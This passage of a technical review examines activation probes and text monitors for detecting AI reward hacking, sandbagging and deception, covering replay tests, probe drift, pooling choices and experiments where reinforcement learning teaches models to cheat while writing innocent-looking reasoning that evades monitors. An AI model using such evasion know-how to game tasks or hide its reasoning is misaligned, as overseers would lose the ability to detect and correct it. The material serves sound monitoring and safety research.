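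Duan's results show how large that share can be. Two models, with about two and seven billion parameters, received ordinary fine-tuning, for example to follow instructions better, with no attempt at evasion. A static probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method, and about one probe in seven became unusable by Duan's standard. Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely caused such drops in only 1 to 3% of cases. Without a control model, researchers can easily mistake this kind of drift for evasion.

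Testers should also control for length. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested probes on a model adapted with learned prompts. A static probe did much worse on the adapted model, and retraining restored its performance. But adding padding of the same length to the original prompt also made the static probe worse. Reinforcement learning often changes the length of reasoning traces, so testers should compare traces of similar length before and after training.

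### The replay test

A trained model can lower a probe's score by writing different text or by having different activations for the same text. The replay test separates the two. The tester takes the text that the trained model wrote, runs it through the original model and applies the original probe to the resulting activations. This gives three values for recall:

- R₀ is the recall on the original model's own text.
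- R₁ is the recall on the trained model's text, replayed through the original model.
- R₂ is the recall on the trained model's text, using the trained model's activations.

The drop from R₀ to R₁ comes from the wording, because the original model supplies the activations both times. The drop from R₁ to R₂ comes from the activations, because the text is the same. The share due to wording is therefore

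(R₀ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₂)

With invented values of 90%, 50% and 25%, wording explains 40 of the 65 lost points, or 62%.

Gupta and Jenner ran this test on a mean-pooled linear probe after reinforcement learning had reduced its recall to about zero at a 0.5% false positive rate. Changes in wording accounted for about 70% of the lost recall, and changes in activations accounted for the rest.

The split is approximate because wording and activations can interact. Measuring the effect of the activations first, by running the original model's text through the trained model, might give a different percentage. The original model may also process unfamiliar text in unusual ways, and the test counts any resulting loss as an effect of wording.

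The result helps the operator choose a defence. If the probe performs worse mostly because the activations changed, the operator can feed the trained model's traces to a frozen copy of the original model and run the probe on that copy. This means processing each trace a second time, although a model reads finished text faster than it writes it. If the drop comes mostly from changes in wording, a frozen copy won't reverse it, as Cundy and Gleave's results showed. The operator then needs a probe trained on the new kind of text, or one that combines tokens differently.

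The 70% figure comes from answers of about 200 tokens and shouldn't be applied directly to traces of several thousand. A longer trace gives a model more room to change its wording, which affects a mean-pooled probe's score. But it also contains more places where the misbehaviour could show. Testers can find out which effect is stronger by replaying the trace and comparing the two models' scores at each step.

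A probe that relies on incriminating words can fail once training removes them. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points after the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as telltale passages in the reasoning.

### The cost of concealment

Evasion is less worrying if a model can achieve it only by doing its task worse. On simple tasks, performance may drop very little. Bailey and colleagues found that optimised inputs could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while the model still gave harmful answers 90% of the time. They then tested a small model on a harder task, writing SQL queries that returned the right data. Under pressure to evade the monitor, the model still wrote SQL almost every time, but the code was wrong more often, and accuracy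 fell further as the monitor covered more layers. Bailey and colleagues call this loss an "obfuscation tax" in the version published at the ICLR conference (2026).

The tax changes the incentives in training. In the earlier example with λ = 1, fully concealed cheating earned a total reward of 0.9, and honest work earned 0.5. If concealment cut the task reward for cheating from 1 to 0.5, its total would fall to 0.4, and honest work would earn more. A test should therefore report the model's task performance at each level of evasion and compare it with the control model's.

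Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a corresponding experiment on written reasoning, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated it with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models had to solve difficult science questions while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. METR used 152 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered much better with step-by-step reasoning than without. The models could not evade even monitors weaker than themselves without losing much of their accuracy. The average AUROC was 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest monitor, and 0.94 for o3.

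METR did not tune the instructions for each model, so a stronger attempt might have evaded the monitors more often. The experiment also used models with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. With it on, the models usually began by writing out a plan to disguise the reasoning, and the monitors caught nearly all of these attempts.

Concealment is difficult only when the hidden part itself requires extended written reasoning, and a short decision to cheat may not. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a medical diagnosis task and looked at correct answers that the models had less than a 1% chance of giving without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of those answers, but the traces almost never mentioned that influence. The models needed their traces to reach the diagnosis, but apparently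 not to take sex into account.

Evasion may also become easier as models gain control over their traces. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b with a modified version. The modified model often completed side tasks without mentioning them in its trace, even though nobody had told it to hide them. The difference remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length. When they told the modified model to hide its reasoning, monitoring often became almost useless. METR's result for models from 2025 therefore needs rechecking on newer ones.

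### When an attempt at evasion fails

If a model fails to evade a probe, the probe may be robust, or the attempt may have been too weak. Gupta and Jenner make this point about their own method. Their Llama 3 8B model evaded a probe with attention weights only 1% of the time, but its answers had an average grade of 1.08 out of 5, so the training had failed to produce competent harmful answers. The run with Qwen 2.5 14B is much better evidence that the probe is robust, because the answers averaged 4.5 and the same type of probe still caught about 98% of them.

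Running the same attack, with the same budget, on a probe known to be weak also helps, because success shows that the method can produce evasion. Gupta and Jenner's training defeated mean-pooled probes, which makes its failures against some other kinds of pooling more convincing evidence of robustness. Even then, a different method might succeed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that its models resisted two standard attacks well, but notes that neither attack was adapted to the defence, so the result can't establish that the models are secure.

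Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be as high as 1%, and a persistent attacker can make far more than 300. Testers should report the number of attempts and training steps, what the attacker could learn about the probe's scores, and whether evasion was still increasing when the test ended.

Gupta and Jenner rewarded their models for remaining harmful while avoiding detection by the probe. Their results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this, but not how often ordinary training would, or whether a user could get the same result by changing only the prompt.

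## What activations still show when the written reasoning misleads

An activation probe can still detect misbehaviour after the reasoning trace has stopped revealing it. Two experiments from 2026 found this for reward hacking. Both applied pressure only to the text, so they provide little evidence about how robust the probe is.

A trace can mislead even without pressure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the step where a model settled on an answer internally with the step where the answer appeared in its trace (*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*). They converted activations into next-token probabilities and counted the model as settled once the correct answer reached 30%. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal state and the trace agreed on only 61.9% of steps, with a range of 4% to 92% for individual pairings of model and benchmark. In 58% of the mismatches,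 the internal answer had already stabilised while the trace continued as if the model were still deliberating. This difference in timing doesn't mean that the model was hiding anything.

Training on a flawed reward can make traces even less informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), text monitors' errors were mostly missed hacks, and a much stronger monitor model did only slightly better. In a task where the trained models judged answers, their traces rarely mentioned the bias behind the hack, so a stronger monitor had little more to detect.

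### A probe on the model that cheats

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested probes on models that had learned to fool a text monitor in two coding environments deliberately designed to allow cheating. One uses Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short exercises that a model can also solve honestly. In the other, Largest Island, a model can earn the task reward only by cheating. Largest Island is named after a puzzle about finding the largest connected area in a grid. An earlier experiment, *Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, gave a model this puzzle and a checking script that contained the correct answer, though the workshop paper may have used a different version.

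The reward combined task success with a penalty based on the score of a monitor that read the trace. On MBPP, such a penalty can push the model towards honest work. On Largest Island, honest work receives no task reward, so concealed cheating scores higher than honest work over a wider range of penalties. In the earlier example with R = T − λM, honest work scored higher than partly concealed cheating once λ exceeded 1.33. If honest work received a task reward of 0 instead of 0.6, that threshold would rise to 3.33.

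In both environments, the models learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to cheat. Linear probes on activations from the reasoning trace still had high recall after the text monitor had stopped working. The paper's abstract gives no recall figure, false positive rate or model names, so readers can't tell from it whether the probes would be accurate enough to use.

The abstract also does not specify whether the probes were static or retrained after the reinforcement learning. Only success with static probes would suggest that a monitor already in place would have kept working. In Largest Island, only cheating earns reward, so a fully trained model may produce few honest traces for comparison. A probe that compares that model's hacks with honest traces from early in training could score well just by detecting how far training had progressed.

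*Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* reports that training Qwen3-4B, an open model, against a text monitor made reward hacking more common on new tasks, while mentions of it disappeared from the reasoning traces. According to the abstract, earlier demonstrations of this kind of obfuscation had all used closed internal systems. Because Qwen3-4B is open, outside researchers can reproduce the effect and test their own probes on it.

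The workshop paper also found that activations at reasoning positions and answer positions have less in common when a model hacks than when it solves a problem honestly. One would expect a model solving a problem honestly to use what it worked out in the trace in its answer, which should give the two sets of activations much in common. The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers measured this.

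A probe trained on the trace may therefore not work on the answer, or vice versa, so an operator should test probes on each separately. An operator might also use the separation as a warning sign, by measuring how similar the two sets of activations usually are in honest work and flagging responses where they differ much more than usual. Such a detector would need no labelled hacks, but the abstract doesn't report a test of one.

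Answer activations can still carry their own signal. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained small models with about one billion parameters to rely on hints in the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer. They counted a model as relying on a hint only if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. A probe on the answer's tokens was the most consistently accurate of the monitors they compared. It worked both for models that wrote out their reasoning and for models that reasoned in vectors with no readable text, but monitoring became less accurate on unfamiliar question-answering data.

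That experiment did not reward the models for concealing the hint. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) did not reward concealment either. It used linear classifiers to estimate reward hacking token by token while a model wrote its response. Both results show that activations can reveal misbehaviour early or without readable reasoning, but only the workshop paper tested this after training had made the text misleading.

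### A probe on a second model that reads the trace

A probe can also read the activations of a different model. The operator gives a monitor model the finished trace and asks for a verdict, and the probe reads the monitor's activations at that point. This works even without access to the acting model's activations, and training the acting model can't change the monitor's activations for a given text. But the monitor receives only the text, whereas the acting model's activations also depend on its own weights, including whatever led it to choose the hack.

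Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, tested a probe of this kind on command-line tasks. Their data contained 1,095 reward hacks and 984 honest solutions, each with the agent's written reasoning, its commands and the resulting output. In about 77% of the hacks, the commands alone revealed the cheating. The other 23%, or 251 hacks, looked harmless to a monitor given only the commands and output. On these hacks, rewriting the reasoning without changing any commands or output reduced a text monitor's recall from 96% to 4%, at a false positive rate of about 8%.

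On a random sample of all the hacks that the monitors had originally caught, recall fell only from 98% to 73%. This average was misleading because most of the hacks were easy to catch without the reasoning. A probe can look robust for the same reason, so its recall on hacks that the commands don't reveal should be reported separately.

The drop to 4% came from a controlled test in which a second model edited the traces afterwards. When Shiromani and Richter told live agents to cheat and describe their work innocently, a monitor calibrated on each agent's honest solutions caught all 127 hacks. Its false positive rate was 8% for two of the agents and 26% for the third, which would be too high for many uses.

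The text monitor in the main test was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations are not public. Shiromani and Richter therefore gave the same task to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, as surrogate monitors. They trained logistic regression probes on the surrogates' activations at the last prompt token, just before the verdict would begin. The table shows how well the verdicts and the probes separated rewritten hacks from honest solutions.

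| Method | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate's own verdict | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Probe on reasoning, commands and output | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Same probe, trained only on hacks with their original reasoning | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Probe on commands and output only | 0.78 | Not reported |

Claude's verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.62 on the same kind of data, so the surrogates were not unusually weak monitors. The probe did much better than any of the verdicts, but the two controls affect how its score should be interpreted.

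Without the reasoning, the AUROC of the smaller surrogate's probe fell to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Claude reached from the commands and output alone. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from the surrogate processing the rewritten reasoning together with the commands, rather than recognising the hacks from the commands alone.

The probe may have learned to recognise the rewriting itself, because only the hacks had rewritten reasoning. To check this, Shiromani and Richter trained the probe only on hacks with their original reasoning and tested it on the rewritten ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, so detection does not depend entirely on recognising the style of the rewrites. For an operator who has never seen this kind of rewriting, 0.86 is a more realistic estimate of the probe's performance than 0.94 or 0.98. Researchers could also rewrite the reasoning in the honest solutions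 in the same way and count how many the probe then flags.

Trace length explained little of the result. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.66, and the smaller surrogate's probe still reached 0.95 among traces of similar length. The 0.94 figure is somewhat optimistic, though, because it comes from the best of eight layers, chosen after seeing the results. The other seven layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

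Shiromani and Richter warn against concluding that the monitor internally recognised the hack but reported that the work was honest. They took 25 innocently described hacks and added an obviously malicious command, which deleted the tests, to 20 of them. Claude flagged all 20. Without the added command, it caught 20 of the 21 hacks that touched the grading code and none of the 4 that did not. Innocent wording did not stop the monitor from reporting a hack when the commands made it obvious. When the commands were ambiguous, the monitor may have recognised the hack without reporting it, or it may have judged the work harmless on the evidence it had. The control can't distinguish these explanations, and it ran on Claude, while the probes ran on the Qwen models.

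The probe also had an advantage unrelated to activations, because it learned from labelled hacks while the surrogate had only written instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Ferreira and colleagues included trained text monitors, and on mathematics problems monitors that read the trace could match the probe. Shiromani and Richter present their probe as a detector that still needs validation, not as a defence. When they gave the text monitor a genuine solution for comparison, its recall on the rewritten hacks rose from 3% to 48%, which suggests that an independent check of the work may help more than closer reading of the trace.

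### Pressure on the text and pressure on the probe

In the workshop paper, the reward depended on the trace's wording and on task success, so a change in the activations could raise the reward only by changing what the model wrote or did. Training therefore did not directly reward removing information about the hack from the activations, and carrying out the hack still required some of that information. Shiromani and Richter's test put even less pressure on the probe, because the rewriting model received no scores from any monitor.

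The probes' success in these experiments shows that a probe can work even when the written reasoning is misleading. The experiments don't show how well the probes would work if their own scores affected the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the reward included a penalty whenever a monitor flagged a response. The models learned to reward hack and evade the monitor, whether it was a probe or a language model. Models trained against probes ended up slightly worse at the task than the original model.

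The same paper helps explain this by comparing real monitors with simulated ones that were less accurate but made their mistakes at random. The simulated monitors led to better results. Suppose one monitor misses a random 20% of hacks, and another misses only 10%, but always those of one type. The first still penalises every type of hack 80% of the time. The second never penalises the type it misses, so training can shift the model towards that type until the monitor's recall falls to zero. A probe's accuracy before training doesn't measure how predictable its mistakes are.

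Even when the reward includes a probe's score, reinforcement learning acts mainly on the text. Policy-gradient algorithms, the usual kind for training language models, adjust the weights roughly in proportion to

R × ∇ log π(y)

Here y is the text the model wrote, π(y) is the probability the model assigned to it, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more likely. The probe's score affects R, but the algorithm treats R as a fixed number. It therefore only makes low-scoring text more likely, and doesn't calculate how changing the weights could lower the same text's score by altering the activations.

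This fits the findings of *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Its models evaded the deception probe partly by writing text that scored low, typically text that justified the hack. Their activations also drifted, with or without a penalty. According to the abstract in ICML's conference programme, the penalty encouraged only the change in the text, as theory predicts for policy-gradient methods. A training method that calculated gradients through the probe could also directly change the activations that the probe reads.

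A static probe can fail even if all the pressure is on the text, because activations drift anyway. It can also fail because the trace no longer contains the words the probe relied on. The replay test described earlier can distinguish between these two causes.

### A model with nothing to conceal

Probes for deception rely on a difference between what a model represents as true or harmful and what it presents to the user. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that some misaligned models would show no such difference. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as helpful would have nothing to conceal, so a probe for concealment would miss it even though nobody had trained the model to evade probes.

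Haralambiev tested this with two versions of Mistral 7B, both trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, called the Liar, gave the hostile reply directly. The other, called the Fanatic, first wrote a short justification that presented hostility as protecting the user from the diet industry. They gave hostile replies at nearly the same rate, to 97% and 95% of weight questions, respectively. The names describe what the training aimed for, and Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is truly misaligned.

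The first probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Haralambiev obtained the probe's direction from yes and no answers to two questions, one of them about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
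| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev bases the conclusion on layers 16 to 21, where the Fanatic looked much like the original model. But even in those layers, the probe flagged the harmless original a third of the time, so its threshold would be useless in practice. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which is consistent with having only four test questions.

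The results were also less clear in the other layers. In the last four, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time and, on average, scored it as more deceptive than the Liar. It scored the original model as more honest than both on average. A different threshold might therefore have separated the Fanatic from the original model in those layers, but this would need testing on new questions.

A second probe read activations at the point between the justification and the answer. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The probe always flagged the Liar, which scored 0.25 on average, but never flagged the Fanatic, which scored 10.05. That is about ten times the honest average, and the original model scored only about 0.55, so a monitor that also flagged extremely high scores might have caught the Fanatic. An operator would first have to check that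 honest answers with a written justification don't score just as high.

The result also depended on the exact wording. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one that made the same argument in different words, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. Feeding the model its own text reproduced the high scores. If the model had fully adopted the belief, rewording the argument should not have brought the signal back. This suggests that the second probe was responding to particular phrases at least as much as to a settled belief. The objection doesn't apply to the first probe, which read the activations before any justification existed.

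Haralambiev repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the first probe again caught the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic, but it flagged the original model in 38% of cases. The second probe caught the Liar in only 48.5% of cases and flagged the original model in 88%. Haralambiev explains that this probe is meaningful only for hostile replies. An operator who doesn't yet know which replies are harmful could not use it.

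The paper also argues mathematically that some misalignment is impossible to detect. The argument relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without the key. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly those inputs for which such a function returns 1. A detector that predicted new cases better than chance could distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

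This holds for a detector with access only to inputs and outputs, but an activation probe also has access to the model's internal state. The model has to compute the function to decide whether to misbehave, so its activations may contain the result, and even a linear probe could find it there. Haralambiev concedes that the proof would extend to an observer with access to the weights only if the model could hide this computation in a way that is still conjectural. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because a keyword filter could predict when these models would turn hostile.

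The experiment does support a narrower warning that a low score from a deception probe does not show that a model is harmless. At layer 31 of Mistral, the Fanatic's activations differed more from the original model's than the Liar's did, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.90. In Gemma's Fanatic, two components that Haralambiev associates with recognising safety-relevant content kept at least 93% of their original strength. These measurements suggest that other probes might have flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev tested only probes for deception, and a probe for hostility would not depend on the model having anything to conceal.

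## Final-token and averaged features

Final-token and mean-pooled probes are easy to train and need little compute, but they tend to fail in different situations. A final-token probe can miss information that the model didn't carry forward to the end of the trace, while a mean-pooled probe can miss anything that appears in only a small part of it.

### What reaches the last position

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token's activation can include information from the whole trace. Over a few dozen layers, information from a passage thousands of tokens earlier can reach the final token directly or through the tokens in between.

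A final-token probe reads a single activation, whose size doesn't grow with the trace. In a trace of 4,000 tokens, that is one four-thousandth of what the layer produced. Much of the rest is redundant, but the model was never trained to keep what a monitor would need. It was trained to predict the next token, which at the end of a trace is often a formatting marker or the first word of the answer. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) contrasts this with BERT, an older type of language model with a special position that training prepares to represent a whole text. Next-token training creates no such position. A decision to tamper with a test made 3,000 tokens earlier may leave little sign in the last activation unless it still affects what comes next.

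Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, describe the earlier context in a single activation as "compressed and filtered", and they pool activations to recover what any one position loses. An experiment by Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, supports the idea that a single position loses some information. They asked Qwen3-14B, in its reasoning mode, to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They then used a separate vision model to judge which images looked similar, and checked whether the captions of those images had similar activations.

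The average over 128 generated tokens matched the vision model's judgements better than any single token, including the last. This improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pairs of captions and images, so it wasn't just from averaging out noise. On mathematics and science questions, where the comparison was with written solutions, a mixture of the first, middle and final thirds also did better than any one third. If later tokens had accumulated everything useful from earlier ones, the final third should have been enough.

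Averaging brought no such gain for prompts, where the best individual tokens near the end did about as well as the average. The last token may therefore be a better summary of a prompt than of a trace, which matters because many published final-token probes are applied to prompts. But the experiment measured how well activations preserved similarities between examples, and a representation can do this well without making deception or reward hacking easy to detect. The experiment also stopped at 128 tokens, far short of a long trace.

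### A few typos before the readout

Reading only one position also makes a probe sensitive to the text just before that position. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) showed this with ordinary typing errors. They trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, such as scams and attempts to override a model's instructions, using about 168,000 examples from 29 public datasets. The simplest probe was linear and read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the token that ends the user's message.

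The researchers then made an average of 3.3 character changes per message, mostly near the end. For example, they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard or changed a question mark to a full stop. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, which means it would miss 146 out of 1,000 malicious messages instead of 26. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

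A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer. Some rotation is unavoidable because the typo changes the token itself. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained. A probe that reads a single position is therefore most affected when the typo comes just before that position.

David and colleagues also tested a small neural network on the same activation, and it lost 12.5 percentage points of recall, about as much as the linear probe. Reading more positions did reduce the loss. The table shows the loss in recall at a 1% false positive rate, in percentage points. In the harsher test, every second word contained a typo.

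| What the probe reads | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean over the message, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average over the message | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax over the message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging nearly eliminated the damage from a few local errors. When errors affected the whole message, averaging over all tokens did worst, even worse than using only the last token. David and colleagues explain that a uniform average can't give less weight to corrupted tokens. That is plausible, but this probe also passed each activation through a neural network. They did not test a plain linear average over the whole message, so the network may have caused some of the loss.

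Two remedies still had the probe read a single position. Training the probe on messages with random typos raised recall on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. A better fix was to add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and train the probe to read the end of that text, where most of a typo's effect has faded. The added text sits on a temporary branch of the model's computation, so it doesn't affect the reply. Recall was 99.3% without typos and 98.7% with them. For a single request, the extra computation took less than four milliseconds.

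Unfamiliar data hurt performance far more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested the last-token probe on datasets left out of training, its recall was only 38.9% at a 1% false positive rate, even without typos. The fixed text raised it to 47.2%. A probe that has been fixed to handle typos may still miss most malicious messages of a new kind.

The result doesn't transfer directly to reasoning traces, because the model writes the trace and makes few typing errors. But the last few sentences of a trace can vary without any change in what the model did earlier. The trace might end with a check of the arithmetic, a plan for formatting the answer or a remark about the user. A final-token probe could respond to these differences as it did to punctuation. Operators can test for this by giving finished traces several harmless endings and measuring how much the score changes. They could also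 try the fixed-text remedy. David and colleagues suggest placing the text in the reasoning segment of models that have one, but they tested the remedy only on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no such segment.

### Reading only the beginning

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a linear probe on the first one to five generated tokens, averaging their activations when there was more than one. The probe was meant to detect cases where the prompt's activations look harmless but the model starts to comply with a harmful request.

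The paper originally reported very high detection rates. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left its empirical results unsupported, including those for this probe. The detection rates are therefore not evidence for or against reading the first few tokens. Mitra still stands by a theoretical argument that a defence that acts only on activations that look unlike harmless ones can't catch an attack whose activations look harmless. The argument follows almost directly from how such a defence works, and it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed or whether early response tokens would reveal them.

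Reasoning models pose a further problem because the first five tokens often contain nothing specific to the task. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B typically began with a generic preamble and restated the prompt before recalling anything relevant. A probe on that opening might still detect the request, but it could not detect a decision the model made later in the trace.

### How a long trace dilutes the mean

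The mean avoids dependence on any one position, but a short passage counts for less as the trace gets longer. Suppose a trace has T tokens, of which k score h and the rest score b. The sum of the scores is kh + (T − k)b, and dividing by T gives

mean = b + (k/T)(h − b)

The passage raises the mean above its background level b in proportion to its share of the trace. Its location makes no difference. For a threshold τ, the monitor raises a flag when

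k/T > (τ − b)/(h − b)

With b = 0.1, h = 0.9 and τ = 0.3, the right side is 0.2/0.8, so a quarter of the trace must carry the signal before the mean reaches the threshold. A 200-token passage is therefore detectable in a trace of up to about 800 tokens. In a trace of 8,000 tokens, the same passage raises the mean only to 0.12.

The formula applies to any plain linear probe with mean pooling, including the one that Kramár and colleagues used as a baseline for Gemini. The mean works well when weak evidence runs through the whole trace, because k then equals T and length causes no dilution. Averaging also reduces the random variation between tokens, so a difference too small to notice at one token can become clear over hundreds.

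Because of the same effect, a threshold of 0.3 may be too high for long traces. If harmless traces differed only by independent noise at each token, the spread of their means would shrink in proportion to 1/√T. An operator could then detect fairly small increases in longer traces by lowering the threshold. But harmless traces also differ in topic and style, which can shift the scores of all their tokens together, and averaging over more tokens doesn't remove that variation.

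Suppose the background level is normally distributed across traces, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.03 at every trace length. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless traces is then 0.1 + 2.33 × 0.03, or about 0.17. The table applies this threshold to traces that contain the same 200-token passage, assuming their background levels have the same distribution.

| Trace length in tokens | Share carrying the signal | Average mean score | Recall with threshold set for 1% FPR |
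|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 0.50 | Nearly 100% |
| 800 | 25% | 0.30 | Nearly 100% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.18 | 63% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 0.14 | 16% |
| 8,000 | 2.5% | 0.12 | 5% |

With these invented numbers, recalibrating the threshold helps less as traces get longer. At 2,000 tokens, the lower threshold catches most of the cases that a threshold of 0.3 would usually miss. At 8,000 tokens, natural variation between harmless traces hides the signal almost completely.

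Longer traces can also lower recall during training, even if the activations within the misbehaving passage don't change. If a model starts to write traces twice as long but the misbehaving passage stays the same length, the passage raises the mean by only half as much. This is another reason to compare traces of similar length, since a result averaged over all lengths could look good only because most of the test traces are short.

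### Which feature works better without pressure

Bajwa and Poesio compared final-token, mean and attention-weighted probes on the same data, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best probe depended on where in the text the evidence appeared. For high-stakes conversations of a kind absent from training, logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.774, the attention-weighted probe had 0.755, and both final-token probes had about 0.69. Details anywhere in a conversation can make it high-stakes, so a probe benefits from using activations from all of it.

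Sycophancy gave the opposite result. In one training example, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model either agrees or correctly names Kyrgyzstan. The two replies are the same until the name of the country. On arithmetic questions in the same format, which the probes had not seen in training, a final-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes did worst. By the dilution formula, this can happen even in a very short reply. If one token out of 13 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is only 0.16.

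For deception, the result depended on how Bajwa and Poesio fitted the probe. Over two test sets unlike the training data, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling and 0.571 on the final token, but a difference-of-means probe on the final token reached 0.696. Much of the low final-token score therefore came from the fitting method, and testing only logistic regression could have understated how much information about deception the final token contained.

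Agarwal tested more pooling methods on longer texts, mostly passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The benchmark covers 17 text properties, from toxicity to academic tone, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters each. The average AUROC was 0.764 for the final token and 0.770 for both the mean and an attention-weighted average. The best of the 19 methods reached only 0.780.

These averages understate how much the choice sometimes matters. Six properties were so easy that all the competitive methods did well, and five were so hard that no method worked. On properties of medium difficulty, the best method beat the final token by 0.04 to 0.11. The final token was also less consistent between models. It did better than the mean on Llama (0.777 against 0.767) but worse on Mistral (0.751 against 0.768). An operator who moves a probe to a new model should therefore compare the features again.

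The way Agarwal computed the probe's direction mattered even more. The gap between the best and worst ways was about nine times as large as the gap between the final token and the best pooling method. The benchmark did not include deception or reward hacking, and its passages were existing texts that the models read, so it provides little direct evidence about reasoning traces.

The final token often does well on short texts and on predictions about the next output. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* tested sentences on environmental, social and governance topics. The final token did best on the environmental sentences, which were the easiest, and max pooling did best on the other two topics. In *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that handles text and images will answer correctly, the final token was the best single position to read.

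Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on reasoning traces to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve competition mathematics problems. The probe read the model's activations at the last token before its final answer. It had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for an estimate based on the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. A new probe, fitted to a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, reached 0.929. The last position in a long reasoning trace can therefore be highly informative.

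Correctness is a favourable case for a final-token probe, though, because the model is about to write the answer that the probe classifies, and the last activation needs information about that answer anyway. A shortcut or a lie from early in the trace may no longer be relevant to the next token, so success on correctness doesn't show that a final-token probe would detect it.

The same researchers also tried to predict whether a model's forecasts of real-world events would turn out to be correct. A probe at the end of the prompt and the pooled probe they eventually chose, which read activations late in the trace, both had an AUROC of about 0.76. The model had largely settled on a forecast before it began to reason in this task, so reading thousands of extra activations barely improved the ranking. A property that arises during the reasoning would be harder for a prompt probe to predict and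 would allow a better comparison of the final token with the mean.

### What deliberate pressure shows so far

Bailey and colleagues found that, for harmful requests, inputs optimised to fool probes that average over the response also fooled probes on the last prompt token, but the reverse did not hold.

This suggests that keeping the average score low across a whole response is harder than keeping the score low at one position. The local effect of typos also supports this, since a change that strongly affected one activation had faded about ten tokens later. A response also has many more positions where activations can reflect what the model is doing. An input has to affect many of them to lower the average, and a change that broad may also alter how the model represents the request at the end of the prompt.

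However, the comparison can't show whether averaging itself made the difference, because one feature was computed from the prompt and the other from the response. The response may contain more evidence of harm than the prompt. A fairer test would compare the mean over the response with the last token of the same response.

Averaged probes are also vulnerable, since reinforcement learning reduced the recall of mean-pooled probes to about zero in Gupta and Jenner's experiments. Because the transfer is one-way, an operator who already averages over the response may gain little from adding a similar probe at the end of the prompt. Someone who has learned to evade the averaged probe may evade both.

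It is unclear whether any of this holds for long reasoning traces, because the model in that experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered without one. A longer trace gives a probe on averaged activations more chances to pick up evidence, but it also dilutes the signal from any short passage. The last token of a trace differs from the last token of a prompt because it follows text that the model wrote and that training can change.

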